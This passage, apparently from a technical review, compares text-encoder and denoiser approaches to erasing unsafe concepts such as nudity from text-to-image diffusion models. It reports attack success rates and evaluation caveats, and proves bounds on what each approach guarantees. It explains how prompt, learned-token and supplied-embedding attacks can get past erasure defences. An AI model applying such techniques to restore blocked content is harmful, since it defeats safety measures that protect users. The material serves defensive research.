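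The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is small when the discriminator classifies concept tokens as anchor tokens. The preservation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pres}}$ keeps the anchor embeddings close to $h_t^{a,\mathrm{orig}}$, their values under the original encoder. Without this loss, the encoder could make concept and anchor embeddings alike by moving the harmless prompts toward the concept. The discriminator and the encoder are trained alternately. For nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the preservation loss has twice the weight of the adversarial loss.

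During training, the discriminator receives anchors from the current encoder, not the original one. When the researchers kept the anchors fixed, the discriminator soon became too good for its feedback to help the encoder.

The training also covers every token of the prompt, including words that have nothing to do with the concept. When the adversarial loss was applied only to the tokens that name the concept, MMA-Diffusion's attack success rate was 28.3%, compared with 1.2% for the full method. Even if CLIP's encoder picks up a concept at one token in its first layer, self-attention spreads information about the concept to other positions, where the denoiser can still use it.

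The anchors do not have to name a replacement. When Farashah and colleagues trained with anchors made by deleting the word for nudity, robustness decreased only slightly. TEA also generalised to subjects rare in its training data. Most of the pairs describe women, yet TEA, unlike RECE, reduced male nudity on I2P about as much as female nudity.

TEA trains in about 5 seconds on one A100 graphics card, while AdvUnlearn, according to Farashah and colleagues, takes about 15 hours. With 250 pairs, batches of 32 and two passes through the data, TEA makes about 16 updates, none of which involves the denoiser. AdvUnlearn makes 1,000 updates and runs 30 attack steps before each one.

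TEA's short training time makes it practical for a developer who receives frequent removal requests. Speed alone is not a reason to update the text encoder, though, because UCE and RECE change only the denoiser and also finish in seconds. TEA's advantage is that such a short training run can also produce a robust model. In its tests with prompts prepared in advance, attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded in about 1% of attempts on average.

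Encoders trained by TEA also transfer to new systems better than the earlier results might suggest. Farashah and colleagues trained the CLIP and T5 encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and loaded them into FLUX.1-dev without further training. The average ASR over three sets of attack prompts dropped from 66% to 25%. For Ring-A-Bell it was still 48%, but many of the images NudeNet flagged showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. LlavaGuard, a model trained to judge image safety, classified 47% of the Ring-A-Bell images as unsafe before TEA and 16% after.

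### DES and a hidden cost in prompt-following

DES is another method that trains only the encoder. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as moving the embeddings of unsafe prompts toward a distant safe anchor and removing the concept's direction from them. DES trains in about 90 seconds, according to Farashah and colleagues, but needs a large dataset and enough memory to hold a table of embeddings.

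DES hardly harms image generation as measured by FID and CLIP score, but it does more damage on TIFA, which uses questions about each image to check whether it contains the objects, numbers, colours and relations in the prompt. Yousaf and colleagues found that DES improved FID from 17.23 to 16.23 and lowered the CLIP score by one point from about 26. On TIFA, the original model scored 76.3, DES 71.6 and AdvUnlearn 63.1. DES lost the most on prompts about food, where its score dropped by 13%.

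The researchers trace this loss to the embeddings. They take a set of $B$ ordinary prompts, scale each embedding $e_i$ to length 1 and measure how far the embeddings lie from their mean $\bar e$:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left\|e_i - \bar e\right\|_2^2.$$

This spread fell to 80% of its original value after DES and to 72% after AdvUnlearn. If the embeddings for "two chairs" and "three chairs" move closer together, the denoiser has less information to tell them apart. Within DES, the kinds of prompt whose embeddings contracted most also tended to lose the most accuracy, with a correlation of −0.86 between remaining spread and accuracy loss. A correlation over a few categories does not prove that contraction caused the errors, but the next result makes this explanation more plausible.

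Many encoder-side methods preserve ordinary prompts one at a time, by keeping each new embedding close to the old one. This may not preserve the differences between prompts. If two embeddings are 0.2 apart and each moves 0.1 toward the other, both stay close to their original positions but become identical. Yousaf and colleagues therefore added two terms to DES. One penalises any loss of spread in the embeddings, and the other preserves the existing similarities between related prompts. The resulting method, SAGE, scored 75.4 on TIFA with an average ASR of 1.2%.

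The damage to prompt-following therefore seems avoidable. A denoiser-side method cannot cause this particular kind of damage, because it leaves the embeddings unchanged, although it may cause similar errors in other ways. TEA may cause the same damage undetected, because its preservation loss also compares embeddings one at a time, and Farashah and colleagues tested ordinary prompts only with FID and the CLIP score.

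### When the encoder is a large language model

Most of this evidence comes from CLIP, and some of the arguments for updating the encoder apply less well to the large language models that newer systems use as text encoders.

Every prompt passes through the text encoder, whatever the encoder's size, so that argument for updating it still holds. If a system has several encoders, the defender probably has to change all of them, because much of the target concept still got through in FLUX when HiRM changed only CLIP.

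A large encoder may still give the defender less control over what the denoiser draws. If newer image models infer much of a sentence's structure themselves, as Spingarn and colleagues concluded, they might combine individually harmless words into an unwanted concept. To prevent this in the encoder, the defender would have to change vectors that many ordinary prompts also use. No one seems to have tested how often models combine words this way, and the problem would matter more for nudity or violence than for an artist's name.

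The argument that text encoders are small no longer holds in general, but training a large one can still be practical. Farashah and colleagues trained all three encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, including the multi-billion-parameter T5, on a single A100, with a separate discriminator for each encoder. The average attack success rate fell from 43% to 7%, though the CLIP score also fell, from 32.25 to 31.13.

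The localisation argument is the weakest for newer systems. Basu and colleagues no longer found a single causal state with T5 or two CLIP encoders, and did not test decoder language models such as Mistral or Qwen. Earlier work on GPT-J, another decoder model, located factual knowledge in the middle layers. A method that changes only the first block, like HiRM, may therefore be a poor fit for these encoders. TEA does not depend on localisation, because it trains the whole encoder except the token vocabulary.

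Reusing an updated encoder is less useful when developers choose different encoders. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 both use CLIP and T5, so TEA's encoders could move from one to the other. FLUX.2 [dev], Qwen-Image and MOSS-Image each use a different language model, so a defender would have to train a separate encoder for each.

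## Which choice withstands prompt attacks better

An attacker limited to writing prompts is the only kind that both types of method are claimed to stop, so their results should be easiest to compare against this attacker. Two papers from 2026 each test many methods and reach opposite rankings. The best methods in one paper update the text encoder, while the best method in the other leaves it fixed.

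### Two papers, two rankings

Farashah and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each method, then tested the resulting models on three sets of ready-made attack prompts. The encoder-side methods include TEA, AdvUnlearn and DES, which Ahn and Jung introduced in *Distorting Embedding Space for Safety* (2025). Safe-CLIP, an older encoder-side method, pulls the embeddings of unsafe prompts toward those of safe counterparts. GLoCE adds small modules to the denoiser that switch on only when the image features resemble the concept.

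| Method | Part changed | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average ASR | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 93.2% | 98.1% | 86.4% | 92.6% | 31.5 |
| TEA | encoder | 1.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 30.7 |
| DES | encoder | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 30.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | encoder | 2.1% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 29.2 |
| GLoCE | denoiser | 3.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 30.2 |
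| SalUn | denoiser | 3.2% | 3.7% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 28.8 |
| ESD | denoiser | 45.6% | 26.2% | 26.1% | 32.6% | 30.6 |
| UCE | denoiser | 75.5% | 21.5% | 33.1% | 43.4% | 31.3 |
| Safe-CLIP | encoder | 52.1% | 65.4% | 50.4% | 56.0% | 31.1 |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that methods working in the text encoder are more robust. The top three rows support this, but Safe-CLIP also changes the encoder and does worse than ESD and UCE. GLoCE, a denoiser-side method, comes within two points of TEA but takes about 20% more time per image. The comparison also leaves out several stronger denoiser-side methods, including STEREO, PARSE and TRuST.

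Mansi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the same concept. Their table includes MACE, which trains the denoiser's cross-attention layers on images of the concept, and both versions of TRuST. The last two columns show results for the attacks that represent their adaptive adversary.

| Method | Part changed | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
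| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 17.9% | 83.5% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 79.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | encoder | 26.0% | 16.0% | 27.3% | 20.0% | 21.1% |
| MACE | denoiser | 2.3% | 7.6% | 37.7% | 14.6% | 17.6% |
| TRuST (CSR) | denoiser | 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| TRuST (CIP) | denoiser | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

TRuST withstands every attack better than AdvUnlearn and does less damage to other images. CIP raises FID by 0.016 and AdvUnlearn by 2.06. Taken at face value, these results show that a defender can resist prompt attacks without changing the text encoder.

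Some of the figures need caution, though. AdvUnlearn's 26.0% on I2P would mean that unlearning nudity made it more common on ordinary prompts. Yousaf and colleagues found the opposite on I2P's sexual prompts, where AdvUnlearn reduced the rate from 34.3% to 1.1%. The 21.1% under UnlearnDiffAtk matches Zhang and colleagues' published result for their encoder in version 1.4, but they measured 16.2% in version 1.5. Mansi and colleagues may have taken the number from that paper, in which case TRuST and AdvUnlearn were not attacked under the same conditions.

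TRuST's own scores vary too. In a separate test of the model at three levels of numerical precision, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 3.9–4.9% of attempts against CIP and 4.9–5.3% against CSR, roughly three to four times the rates in the main table. These rates are still low, about the same as the 5.4% for STEREO and PARSE in the PARSE experiments. But with this much variation between tests, a lead of one or two points over another method is weak evidence of better resistance.

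### One method, three scores

Farashah and colleagues report a success rate of 2.1% for AdvUnlearn on MMA-Diffusion prompts, Mansi and colleagues report 27.3%, and Yousaf and colleagues report 0.3%. The next table lists the MMA-Diffusion results for methods that appear in Mansi and colleagues' table and at least one of the other two.

| Method | Part changed | Farashah and colleagues | Yousaf and colleagues | Mansi and colleagues |
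|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | none | 93.2% | 80.4% | 96.8% |
| UCE | denoiser | 75.5% | – | 86.7% |
| ESD | denoiser | 45.6% | – | 87.3% |
| RECE | denoiser | – | 36.1% | 67.5% |
| MACE | denoiser | – | 8.6% | 37.7% |
| SalUn | denoiser | 3.2% | – | 26.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | encoder | 2.1% | 0.3% | 27.3% |

Every method does worst in the last column, so that test seems harsher in general, not just for AdvUnlearn. Several differences in set-up could contribute.

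All three groups use NudeNet, but with different rules. Mansi and colleagues count an image as a success if NudeNet detects anything other than covered body parts, faces, bare feet or a bare belly. NudeNet also detects armpits, so a sleeveless dress could count as nudity. Farashah and colleagues do not list the classes they count, but some of the images they counted as successes showed only a bare midriff or shoulders, so their rule may be just as broad.

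The rates also depend on the minimum confidence at which a NudeNet detection counts. *Hiding and Recovering Knowledge in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Learnable Prompts* (2024) points out that a higher threshold leaves fewer detections. Farashah and colleagues use a threshold of 0.6, or 0.45 for MMA-Diffusion. Mansi and colleagues describe their detector by its classes but give no threshold, and a low one would raise every rate in their column.

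Mansi and colleagues used version 1.5 of the base model, while the other two groups used version 1.4. This difference probably explains little, since the AdvUnlearn encoder resisted attacks slightly better in version 1.5.

Attacks with the same name can use different prompts in different papers. Farashah and colleagues treat P4D as a black-box test that uses a list of prompts prepared in advance, while Mansi and colleagues describe it as a search that uses the weights of the model under attack. That difference alone could explain why AdvUnlearn scores 1.1% in one paper and 20.0% in the other. With Ring-A-Bell, the unmodified model fails 98.1% of the time in two of the papers and 83.5% in the third, so the prompts or the scoring must differ there too. Farashah and colleagues use only the prompts from MMA-Diffusion, while Mansi and colleagues describe the attack as also including altered input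 images.

None of this fully explains the gap between 2.1% and 27.3%. Until someone reruns both tests, success rates from different papers should not be compared, and comparisons within a single paper deserve more weight.

The most useful of these is by Yousaf and colleagues, because it includes STEREO. They ran five sets of prompts against Stable Diffusion 1.4 with identical generation settings. The average attack success rate was 0.4% for AdvUnlearn, 1.0% for DES, 1.2% for their own SAGE, 2.5% for STEREO, 7.4% for MACE and 18.1% for RECE. STEREO, the best denoiser-side method, is about one or two percentage points behind the encoder-side methods.

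The methods differ more in how accurately their models can still draw what a prompt describes. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks for the right objects, colours and counts, the original model scored 60.8, SAGE 59.8, DES 56.7, AdvUnlearn 54.2 and STEREO 46.7. In this comparison, choosing SAGE over STEREO would make a model only slightly more robust but a good deal more accurate.

### How much depends on the judge

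Farashah and colleagues scored the same images from FLUX.1-dev with both NudeNet and LlavaGuard. They counted an attack as successful under LlavaGuard if LlavaGuard rated the image unsafe because of sexual content or nudity.

| Prompts | No unlearning, NudeNet | No unlearning, LlavaGuard | TEA, NudeNet | TEA, LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.9% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% | 46.8% | 48.1% | 16.5% |
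| P4D | 58.7% | 20.7% | 13.2% | 0.8% |

For the unmodified model on MMA-Diffusion prompts, changing the judge lowers the success rate from 67.9% to 11.5%, a bigger drop than many unlearning methods achieve. In the HiRM experiments, the rate for the same prompts and model was 25.4%. The judge also affects how effective the defence appears. On Ring-A-Bell, TEA removes a third of the successes when NudeNet is the judge and two thirds when LlavaGuard is.

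Farashah and colleagues suspect that NudeNet flags FLUX's images too readily because they are sharper and show more realistic skin. That would explain why some of the flagged images show clothed people. But the researchers did not check LlavaGuard against human labels here, so LlavaGuard may be too lenient.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three annotators label 8,015 images for nudity, violence and horror. The researchers compared four detectors with these labels and chose a model that answers questions about an image as their detector. They then generated Ring-A-Bell prompts for each theme, made ten images per prompt and measured how much each erasure method reduced the number of unsafe images.

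The encoder-side method AdvUnlearn and the denoiser-side method MACE reduced nudity about equally, by 92.1% and 91.9%. The next-best denoiser-side method, SalUn, reduced it by 73.7%. AdvUnlearn did better than MACE on the other themes, with reductions of 99.7% against 91.7% for violence and 83.6% against 59.5% for horror. MACE also had the worst image quality and match to prompts of the 13 methods in the study.

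A fourth judge, the image classifier Q16, gives similar results for ordinary prompts. Yousaf and colleagues used it to check images generated from the I2P prompts about violence, hate, self-harm and three other themes. The unmodified model produced unsafe images for 30.1% of the prompts. The rate was 14.5% with UCE and 12.7% with GLoCE, but 5.1% with AdvUnlearn, 2.2% with DES and 1.4% with SAGE.

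The advantage disappears for everyday objects. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) erased objects such as cars and then asked for variants such as a small red car. The object still appeared in 23.1–23.6% of cases with RECE and 24.7–25.1% with AdvUnlearn, depending on which of four judges scored the images. That difference is within the reported variation. Both kinds of method also failed against a much simpler attack, which uses narrower words and needs no gradients. After the researchers erased a broad category such as vehicles, prompts for members of the category bypassed the erasure more than 80% of the time in six categories.

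### Prompts aimed at an encoder that has changed

The encoder-side lead on ready-made prompts has another possible explanation. According to Mansi and colleagues, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion both prepare their prompts on a substitute model. For early versions of Stable Diffusion, the obvious substitute is the public CLIP text encoder that they all contain. In simplified form, such an attack picks a vector $v_c$ that represents the concept and looks for a prompt whose embedding points the same way:

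$$p' = \arg\max_{p}\; \cos\big(\tau(p),\, v_c\big).$$

If the defender has changed only the denoiser, the deployed model still computes $\tau(p')$, the embedding the attacker intended. If the defender has changed the encoder, the model instead computes $\tau'(p')$, which may be very different. In that case, the attack fails because it was built for a different encoder. Other prompts might still produce a dangerous embedding through $\tau'$, but the test would not find them.

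Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Ring-A-Bell succeeded in 14.0% of attempts when SAGE used a plain version of its loss term for preserving the similarities between related prompts. It succeeded in 2.8% against the final version, which applies the term after shifting the embeddings in the direction of nudity. An encoder that keeps more of the original's structure may therefore let more of the prepared prompts through. Yousaf and colleagues give a slightly different reason, which is that the original structure itself contains associations with nudity.

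Other results suggest that a mismatch is not the full explanation. Safe-CLIP clearly changes the encoder a lot. Its TIFA score was 60.1, compared with 76.3 for the original model, the largest loss in Yousaf and colleagues' comparison. Yet Ring-A-Bell still succeeded against it in 65.4% of attempts. If prepared prompts failed simply because the encoder was different, they should have failed here.

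SAGE stays much closer to the original encoder than DES does, and it is almost as robust as DES. Yousaf and colleagues ranked pairs of ordinary prompts by the distance between their embeddings, before and after unlearning. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.65 for SAGE and 0.34 for DES. SAGE is weaker evidence than Safe-CLIP, because a mismatch would only have to affect the attack prompts, and this comparison used ordinary ones.

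Where the mismatch is real, it gives some protection to a company that keeps its encoder private, because an attacker without access to the deployed encoder must work with a substitute. The company should not rely on this for long. TEA trains so quickly that an attacker who knows the method could train a similar encoder and use it to prepare prompts.

### Prompts aimed at the changed model

White-box attacks avoid the mismatch because they search on the unlearned model itself, including its changed encoder. Farashah and colleagues report that TEA had the lowest attack success rate for nudity under white-box versions of UnlearnDiff, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell. They also removed ten celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attacked the resulting model. Each UnlearnDiff figure in the table is based on 50 images and each Ring-A-Bell figure on 250.

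| Method | Part changed | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA | encoder | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| DES | encoder | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | encoder | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| GLoCE | denoiser | 38.0% | 14.0% |
| UCE | denoiser | 76.0% | 8.4% |
| ESD | denoiser | 92.0% | 16.0% |

The gap is too large to be due to chance. GLoCE's 38% is 19 of 50 images (95% confidence interval roughly 25% to 53%), and TEA's 4% is two of 50 (about 0.5% to 14%). For these methods and this concept, the encoder-side method still resists attacks better when the attacker can search on the changed encoder, so a mismatch cannot explain its advantage. This is the best evidence in favour of updating the encoder.

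GLoCE's results also suggest that tests with prepared prompts may be a poor predictor of resistance to other attacks. GLoCE nearly matched the encoder-side methods against prepared prompts for nudity, but a gradient-based search recovered erased celebrities in more than a third of attempts. Part of the difference may be due to the two tests using different concepts.

These results do not show which side withstands prompt attacks better, because the table omits stronger denoiser-side methods. ESD and UCE date from 2023, and neither searches for attacks during training. The denoiser-side methods STEREO, PARSE and TRuST report that gradient-based prompt attacks on nudity succeed about 5% of the time or less, whereas the published success rates for UnlearnDiffAtk against AdvUnlearn and HiRM are around 20%. Nobody seems to have compared TEA or SAGE with these three denoiser-side methods under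 the same white-box attack.

An attack also counts as a failure if the image contains no face, even though that image may be useless to the user. AdvUnlearn and DES sometimes produce such images when someone asks for an erased celebrity. With ten celebrities erased, DES drew a face in 75.2% of images for ordinary prompts, while TEA did so in at least 96.8%.

UnlearnDiff searches for prompts by following gradients through the encoder. Unlearning may have made these gradients uninformative without eliminating the prompts that work. Defences for image classifiers have repeatedly had this problem. If the gradients are uninformative, a search with another loss, several starting points or a larger budget might succeed where the standard one failed.

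### Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX

Results on newer models add limited evidence to the comparison. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average attack success rate was 7.5% for TEA with all three text encoders updated, 24.9% for DES, and 42.8% without unlearning. It was 25.1% for SAFREE, which intervenes during generation without changing any weights. On MMA-Diffusion prompts, the rate was 5.4% for TEA and 17.7% for DES.

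The paper includes no method that changes the weights of this model's denoiser, because most existing methods of that kind do not apply to it. TEA's result therefore shows that encoder-side unlearning can work with three encoders, but not that it works better than changing the denoiser.

Without any unlearning, attacks on version 3.5 succeeded less than half as often as on version 1.4. If the prompts were prepared on a CLIP encoder, they may carry little meaning for T5, and the same kind of mismatch would then lower the success rate even without a defence. Different training data could also explain the gap. The prompt lists also seem to differ, since the percentages fit 107 Ring-A-Bell prompts for version 1.4 and 79 for version 3.5.

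DES is near-perfect on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but mediocre on version 3.5, and other encoder-side methods also weaken on newer models. With SAGE on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average attack success rate was 12.2%, and Ring-A-Bell succeeded in 30.8% of attempts, compared with 2.8% on version 1.4. On FLUX.1-dev, the average attack success rate measured with NudeNet was 31.8% for DES and 24.5% for TEA. The HiRM experiments on FLUX included denoiser-side methods, but HiRM left T5 unchanged, so that comparison is unfair to the encoder side, just as a comparison with ESD is unfair to the denoiser side.

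### A test that would decide the question

Existing results show that good encoder-side methods clearly resist prompt attacks better than early denoiser-side methods such as ESD and UCE. Whether they also beat the best recent denoiser-side methods is an open question that a single experiment could answer.

For a fair comparison, researchers would apply the strongest methods of each kind, such as TEA, SAGE, STEREO, PARSE and TRuST, to the same base model and concept. They would tune each method until all the models reached the same TIFA score, because a method can always become more robust by doing more damage to other images. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they compared one method on two parts of the model at similar FID.

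The attacker would then run the same search against every model three times. In the first run, the attacker prepares the prompts on the original public encoder. The second run uses a substitute encoder trained with the defender's published method. The third searches on the unlearned model itself, with several losses and a budget that grows until the success rate levels off. For a denoiser-side method, the first two runs should give similar results, because the deployed encoder is the public one. If an encoder-side method does well in the first run but loses its lead in the other two, the lead came from the mismatch between the public encoder and the deployed one. If it keeps its lead in the third run, the changed encoder leaves fewer prompts that work.

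One judge would score all the images without knowing which model had made them, after a check against human labels on images from that same base model. The test would also have to be much larger than those so far. To tell a success rate of 4% from one of 6% with the usual error rates (5% for false alarms and 20% for misses), the researchers would need about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.04\cdot 0.96 + 0.06\cdot 0.94\big)}{(0.06-0.04)^2} \approx 1{,}860$$

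attempts per method, where the comparison on celebrities had 50.

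## What each choice guarantees when the attacker supplies the embedding

The comparisons so far assume that the attacker can only write prompts. An attacker who can pass an embedding directly to the denoiser doesn't need a prompt that the encoder turns into a dangerous embedding. Against this attacker, it matters much more whether the defender changed the text encoder or the denoiser, and part of the difference between these choices follows from the model's structure alone.

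### Why the two choices are not symmetric

Write $h_G(z)$ for the probability, over the starting noise, that the image model $G$ draws the unwanted concept $c$ when it receives the embedding $z$:

$$h_G(z) = \Pr_{\xi}\left[G(z,\xi)\text{ shows } c\right].$$

What the attacker can make the denoiser receive depends on the attacker's access. Someone who only writes prompts can reach the embeddings $\tau(\mathcal{P})$, where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all prompts. Someone who inserts invented token vectors at the encoder's input can reach $\tau(\mathcal{V})$, where $\mathcal{V}$ contains every sequence of input vectors, whether or not they match words. Someone who supplies finished embeddings can reach the whole embedding space $\mathcal{Z}$. These sets are nested:

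$$\tau(\mathcal{P}) \subseteq \tau(\mathcal{V}) \subseteq \mathcal{Z}.$$

They also differ in size. An embedding in SDXL-Turbo has 77 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or 157,696 numbers in total. Prompts have a maximum length and a fixed vocabulary, so $\tau(\mathcal{P})$ is only a finite set of points in that space.

Suppose the defender replaces $\tau$ with $\tau'$ and leaves $G$ alone. An attacker who supplies finished embeddings can then achieve

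$$\sup_{z\in\mathcal{Z}} h_G(z) \;\ge\; \sup_{p\in\mathcal{P}} h_G(\tau(p)).$$

The new encoder $\tau'$ doesn't appear on either side, so this attacker does at least as well as the best prompt did on the original model, however good $\tau'$ is. The attacker doesn't need to search, because the original encoder's embedding of an ordinary prompt produces the same image as before.

Now suppose the defender replaces $G$ with $G'$ and achieves $h_{G'}(z) \le \varepsilon$ for every $z$ in $\mathcal{Z}$. Then for any encoder $\tilde\tau$, including one that the attacker chooses,

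$$\sup_{p\in\mathcal{P}} h_{G'}(\tilde\tau(p)) \le \varepsilon.$$

A guarantee over all of $\mathcal{Z}$ would cover every prompt, every invented token and every supplied embedding. However, a denoiser that is safe on $\tau(\mathcal{P})$ may still generate the concept from embeddings outside that set. Changing only the encoder cannot protect against supplied embeddings, so the defender must change the denoiser, although doing so does not ensure protection.

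### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, $z = (z_1, z_2)$, and the original denoiser draws the concept whenever $z_1 \ge 1$. The original encoder maps a prompt that names the concept to $(2, 0)$, a paraphrase to $(1.5, 0.5)$ and a harmless prompt to $(0, 1)$. No prompt gives a $z_1$ above 2.

One defender updates the encoder so that it divides the first number by four. The three prompts now give $(0.5, 0)$, $(0.375, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$, and no prompt can give a first number above 0.5, which stops every prompt attack. But an invented token may give a larger first number than any word. If the original encoder would have mapped it to $(6, 0)$, the new one maps it to $(1.5, 0)$, and the concept returns. An attacker who passes $(2, 0)$ straight to the denoiser also gets the concept, because the denoiser is unchanged.

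Another defender keeps the encoder and trains the denoiser not to draw the concept for any embedding within a distance of 1 from $(2, 0)$. This covers the paraphrase too, since it lies $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2} \approx 0.71$ away. It doesn't cover $(6, 0)$, which is 4 away, or $(2, 3)$, which is 3 away. A more thorough defender makes the denoiser ignore $z_1$.

| Attacker's input | Encoder updated | Denoiser changed near (2, 0) | Denoiser changed everywhere |
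|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the concept | no concept | no concept | no concept |
| Paraphrase | no concept | no concept | no concept |
| Invented token, originally mapped to (6, 0) | concept | concept | no concept |
| Finished embedding (2, 0) | concept | no concept | no concept |
| Finished embedding (2, 3) | concept | concept | no concept |

The defender achieves the result in the last column without damaging other images here because $z_1$ encodes only the concept. In a real model, the same numbers also encode other content, so trying to cover the whole space will probably damage other images.

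### AdvUnlearn against a learned token

Tests of encoder-side methods usually let the attacker supply an invented token rather than a finished embedding. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall et al., 2023) introduced the attack that many papers call CCE. The attacker has the unlearned model's weights, example images of the concept and moderate compute, and knows the unlearning method, but cannot change any weights. The attack learns a token vector from the example images by textual inversion, like STEREO's search. That vector still passes through the text encoder, so the attack can reach only $\tau'(\mathcal{V})$, not all of $\mathcal{Z}$.

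Zhang and colleagues ran this attack on AdvUnlearn's encoder and compared it with the gradient-based prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Erased concept | ASR, prompt attack | ASR, learned token |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

The learned token succeeds more often than the attack that searches for actual words on every concept. For nudity, the percentages are consistent with 56 successes versus 30, each in 142 attempts, and for Van Gogh's style the learned token's success rate is 14 times as high. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger search space, since a continuous vector can take values that no word has. Two other attacks that search for actual words succeeded in less than 6% of attempts on nudity.

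AdvUnlearn's training already searches for token vectors like these, but without example images, which may be why CCE still finds vectors that AdvUnlearn missed.

STEREO's results in the PARSE experiments show that a method can keep the text encoder fixed and still have a low attack success rate against learned tokens. However, we can't reliably rank STEREO and AdvUnlearn by comparing figures from different papers.

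The 39.44% figure applies only to learned tokens. An attacker who bypasses the updated encoder is using the unmodified denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the attacker supplies the original encoder's embeddings, that denoiser gives the same results as the model without unlearning.

### TEA's bound on the average prompt

Encoder-side methods can still offer a formal guarantee for prompts. Farashah and colleagues prove one for TEA, which trains the encoder to make prompts that contain the concept indistinguishable from harmless ones.

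Let $\mathcal{P}_c$ be a distribution of prompts that produce the concept in the original model, and $\mathcal{P}_a$ a distribution of harmless prompts. For a model $M' = G \circ \tau'$, the concept risk on a distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ is the average probability of drawing the concept:

$$R_{\mathcal{Q}}(M') = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathcal{Q}}\left[h_G(\tau'(p))\right].$$

The new encoder turns the two prompt distributions into two distributions of embeddings, $D^c$ and $D^a$. To measure how different these are, take a set $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers that answer yes (1) or no (0) for each embedding. The $\mathcal{H}$-divergence is

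$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(D^a, D^c) = 2\sup_{\eta\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\Pr_{z\sim D^a}[\eta(z)=1] - \Pr_{z\sim D^c}[\eta(z)=1]\right|.$$

It is 0 if no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ answers yes more often for one distribution than for the other, and 2 if some classifier separates them perfectly. Proposition 1 applies if $\mathcal{H}$ contains every classifier that answers yes exactly when $h_G(z) > t$, for each $t$ from 0 up to but not including 1. In that case,

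$$R_{\mathcal{P}_c}(M') \le R_{\mathcal{P}_a}(M') + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}}(D^a, D^c).$$

The proof is short. The supremum is at least as large as the value for any single classifier, so for every $t$

$$\left|\Pr_{z\sim D^a}[h_G(z)>t] - \Pr_{z\sim D^c}[h_G(z)>t]\right| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}}(D^a, D^c).$$

The mean of any quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over $t$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that it exceeds $t$. Integrating the inequality over $t$ therefore turns the two probabilities into the two concept risks and gives $|R_{\mathcal{P}_a}(M') - R_{\mathcal{P}_c}(M')| \le \frac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}}$, which rearranges to the proposition.

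Suppose harmless prompts produce the concept 1% of the time and, for every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, the rate of "yes" outputs differs by at most 4 percentage points between the two groups. Then the risk on concept prompts is at most 5%.

An average risk of 5% can mean that one prompt in 20 works every time, and an attacker will use that prompt. Applying the proposition to the worst prompt alone does not solve this problem. If $\mathcal{P}_c$ contains only one prompt, and that prompt reliably produces the concept, a threshold classifier separates its embedding from the harmless ones, so the divergence is close to 2 and the bound allows a risk of 100%.

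The proposition doesn't cover supplied embeddings, which come from neither $D^c$ nor $D^a$. Its proof relies on the denoiser staying the same, so that $h_G$ is a fixed function. The original encoder's embeddings still work because the denoiser is unchanged.

Farashah and colleagues estimated the divergence for real prompts with the proxy $\mathcal{A}$-distance. They trained a linear classifier to tell concept prompts from harmless ones, measured its error rate $e$ on new examples and computed $2(1-2e)$. An error rate of 50%, the same as guessing, gives a distance of 0, and 25% gives 1. TEA lowered this distance more than DES did. The distance fell in every transformer layer of the encoder, with the largest drops in the last layers.

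The measurement supports the method but doesn't give a value for the bound, because the proposition's classifiers depend on the whole denoiser and may detect differences that a linear classifier on averaged token vectors misses. The argument for a low bound also depends on using the specially written harmless counterparts, since the distance between concept prompts and everyday image captions stayed close to 2 after training. That separation is desirable, because an encoder that made all prompts look alike would be useless.

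The paper also proves that an idealised version of the training has an equilibrium at which the two distributions of embeddings are identical and the divergence is 0. This requires a discriminator that can represent any function and an encoder flexible enough to match the distributions without moving the harmless prompts too far. Since an encoder gives each prompt one embedding, concept prompts would have to have exactly the same embeddings as harmless ones. The theorem does not show that a few seconds of training reach this equilibrium.

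### What a certificate covers

*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* comes closer to the attacker who supplies embeddings, because Mansi and colleagues sample embeddings directly. Starting from the embedding $x_c$ of a prompt that contains the concept, they define a neighbourhood

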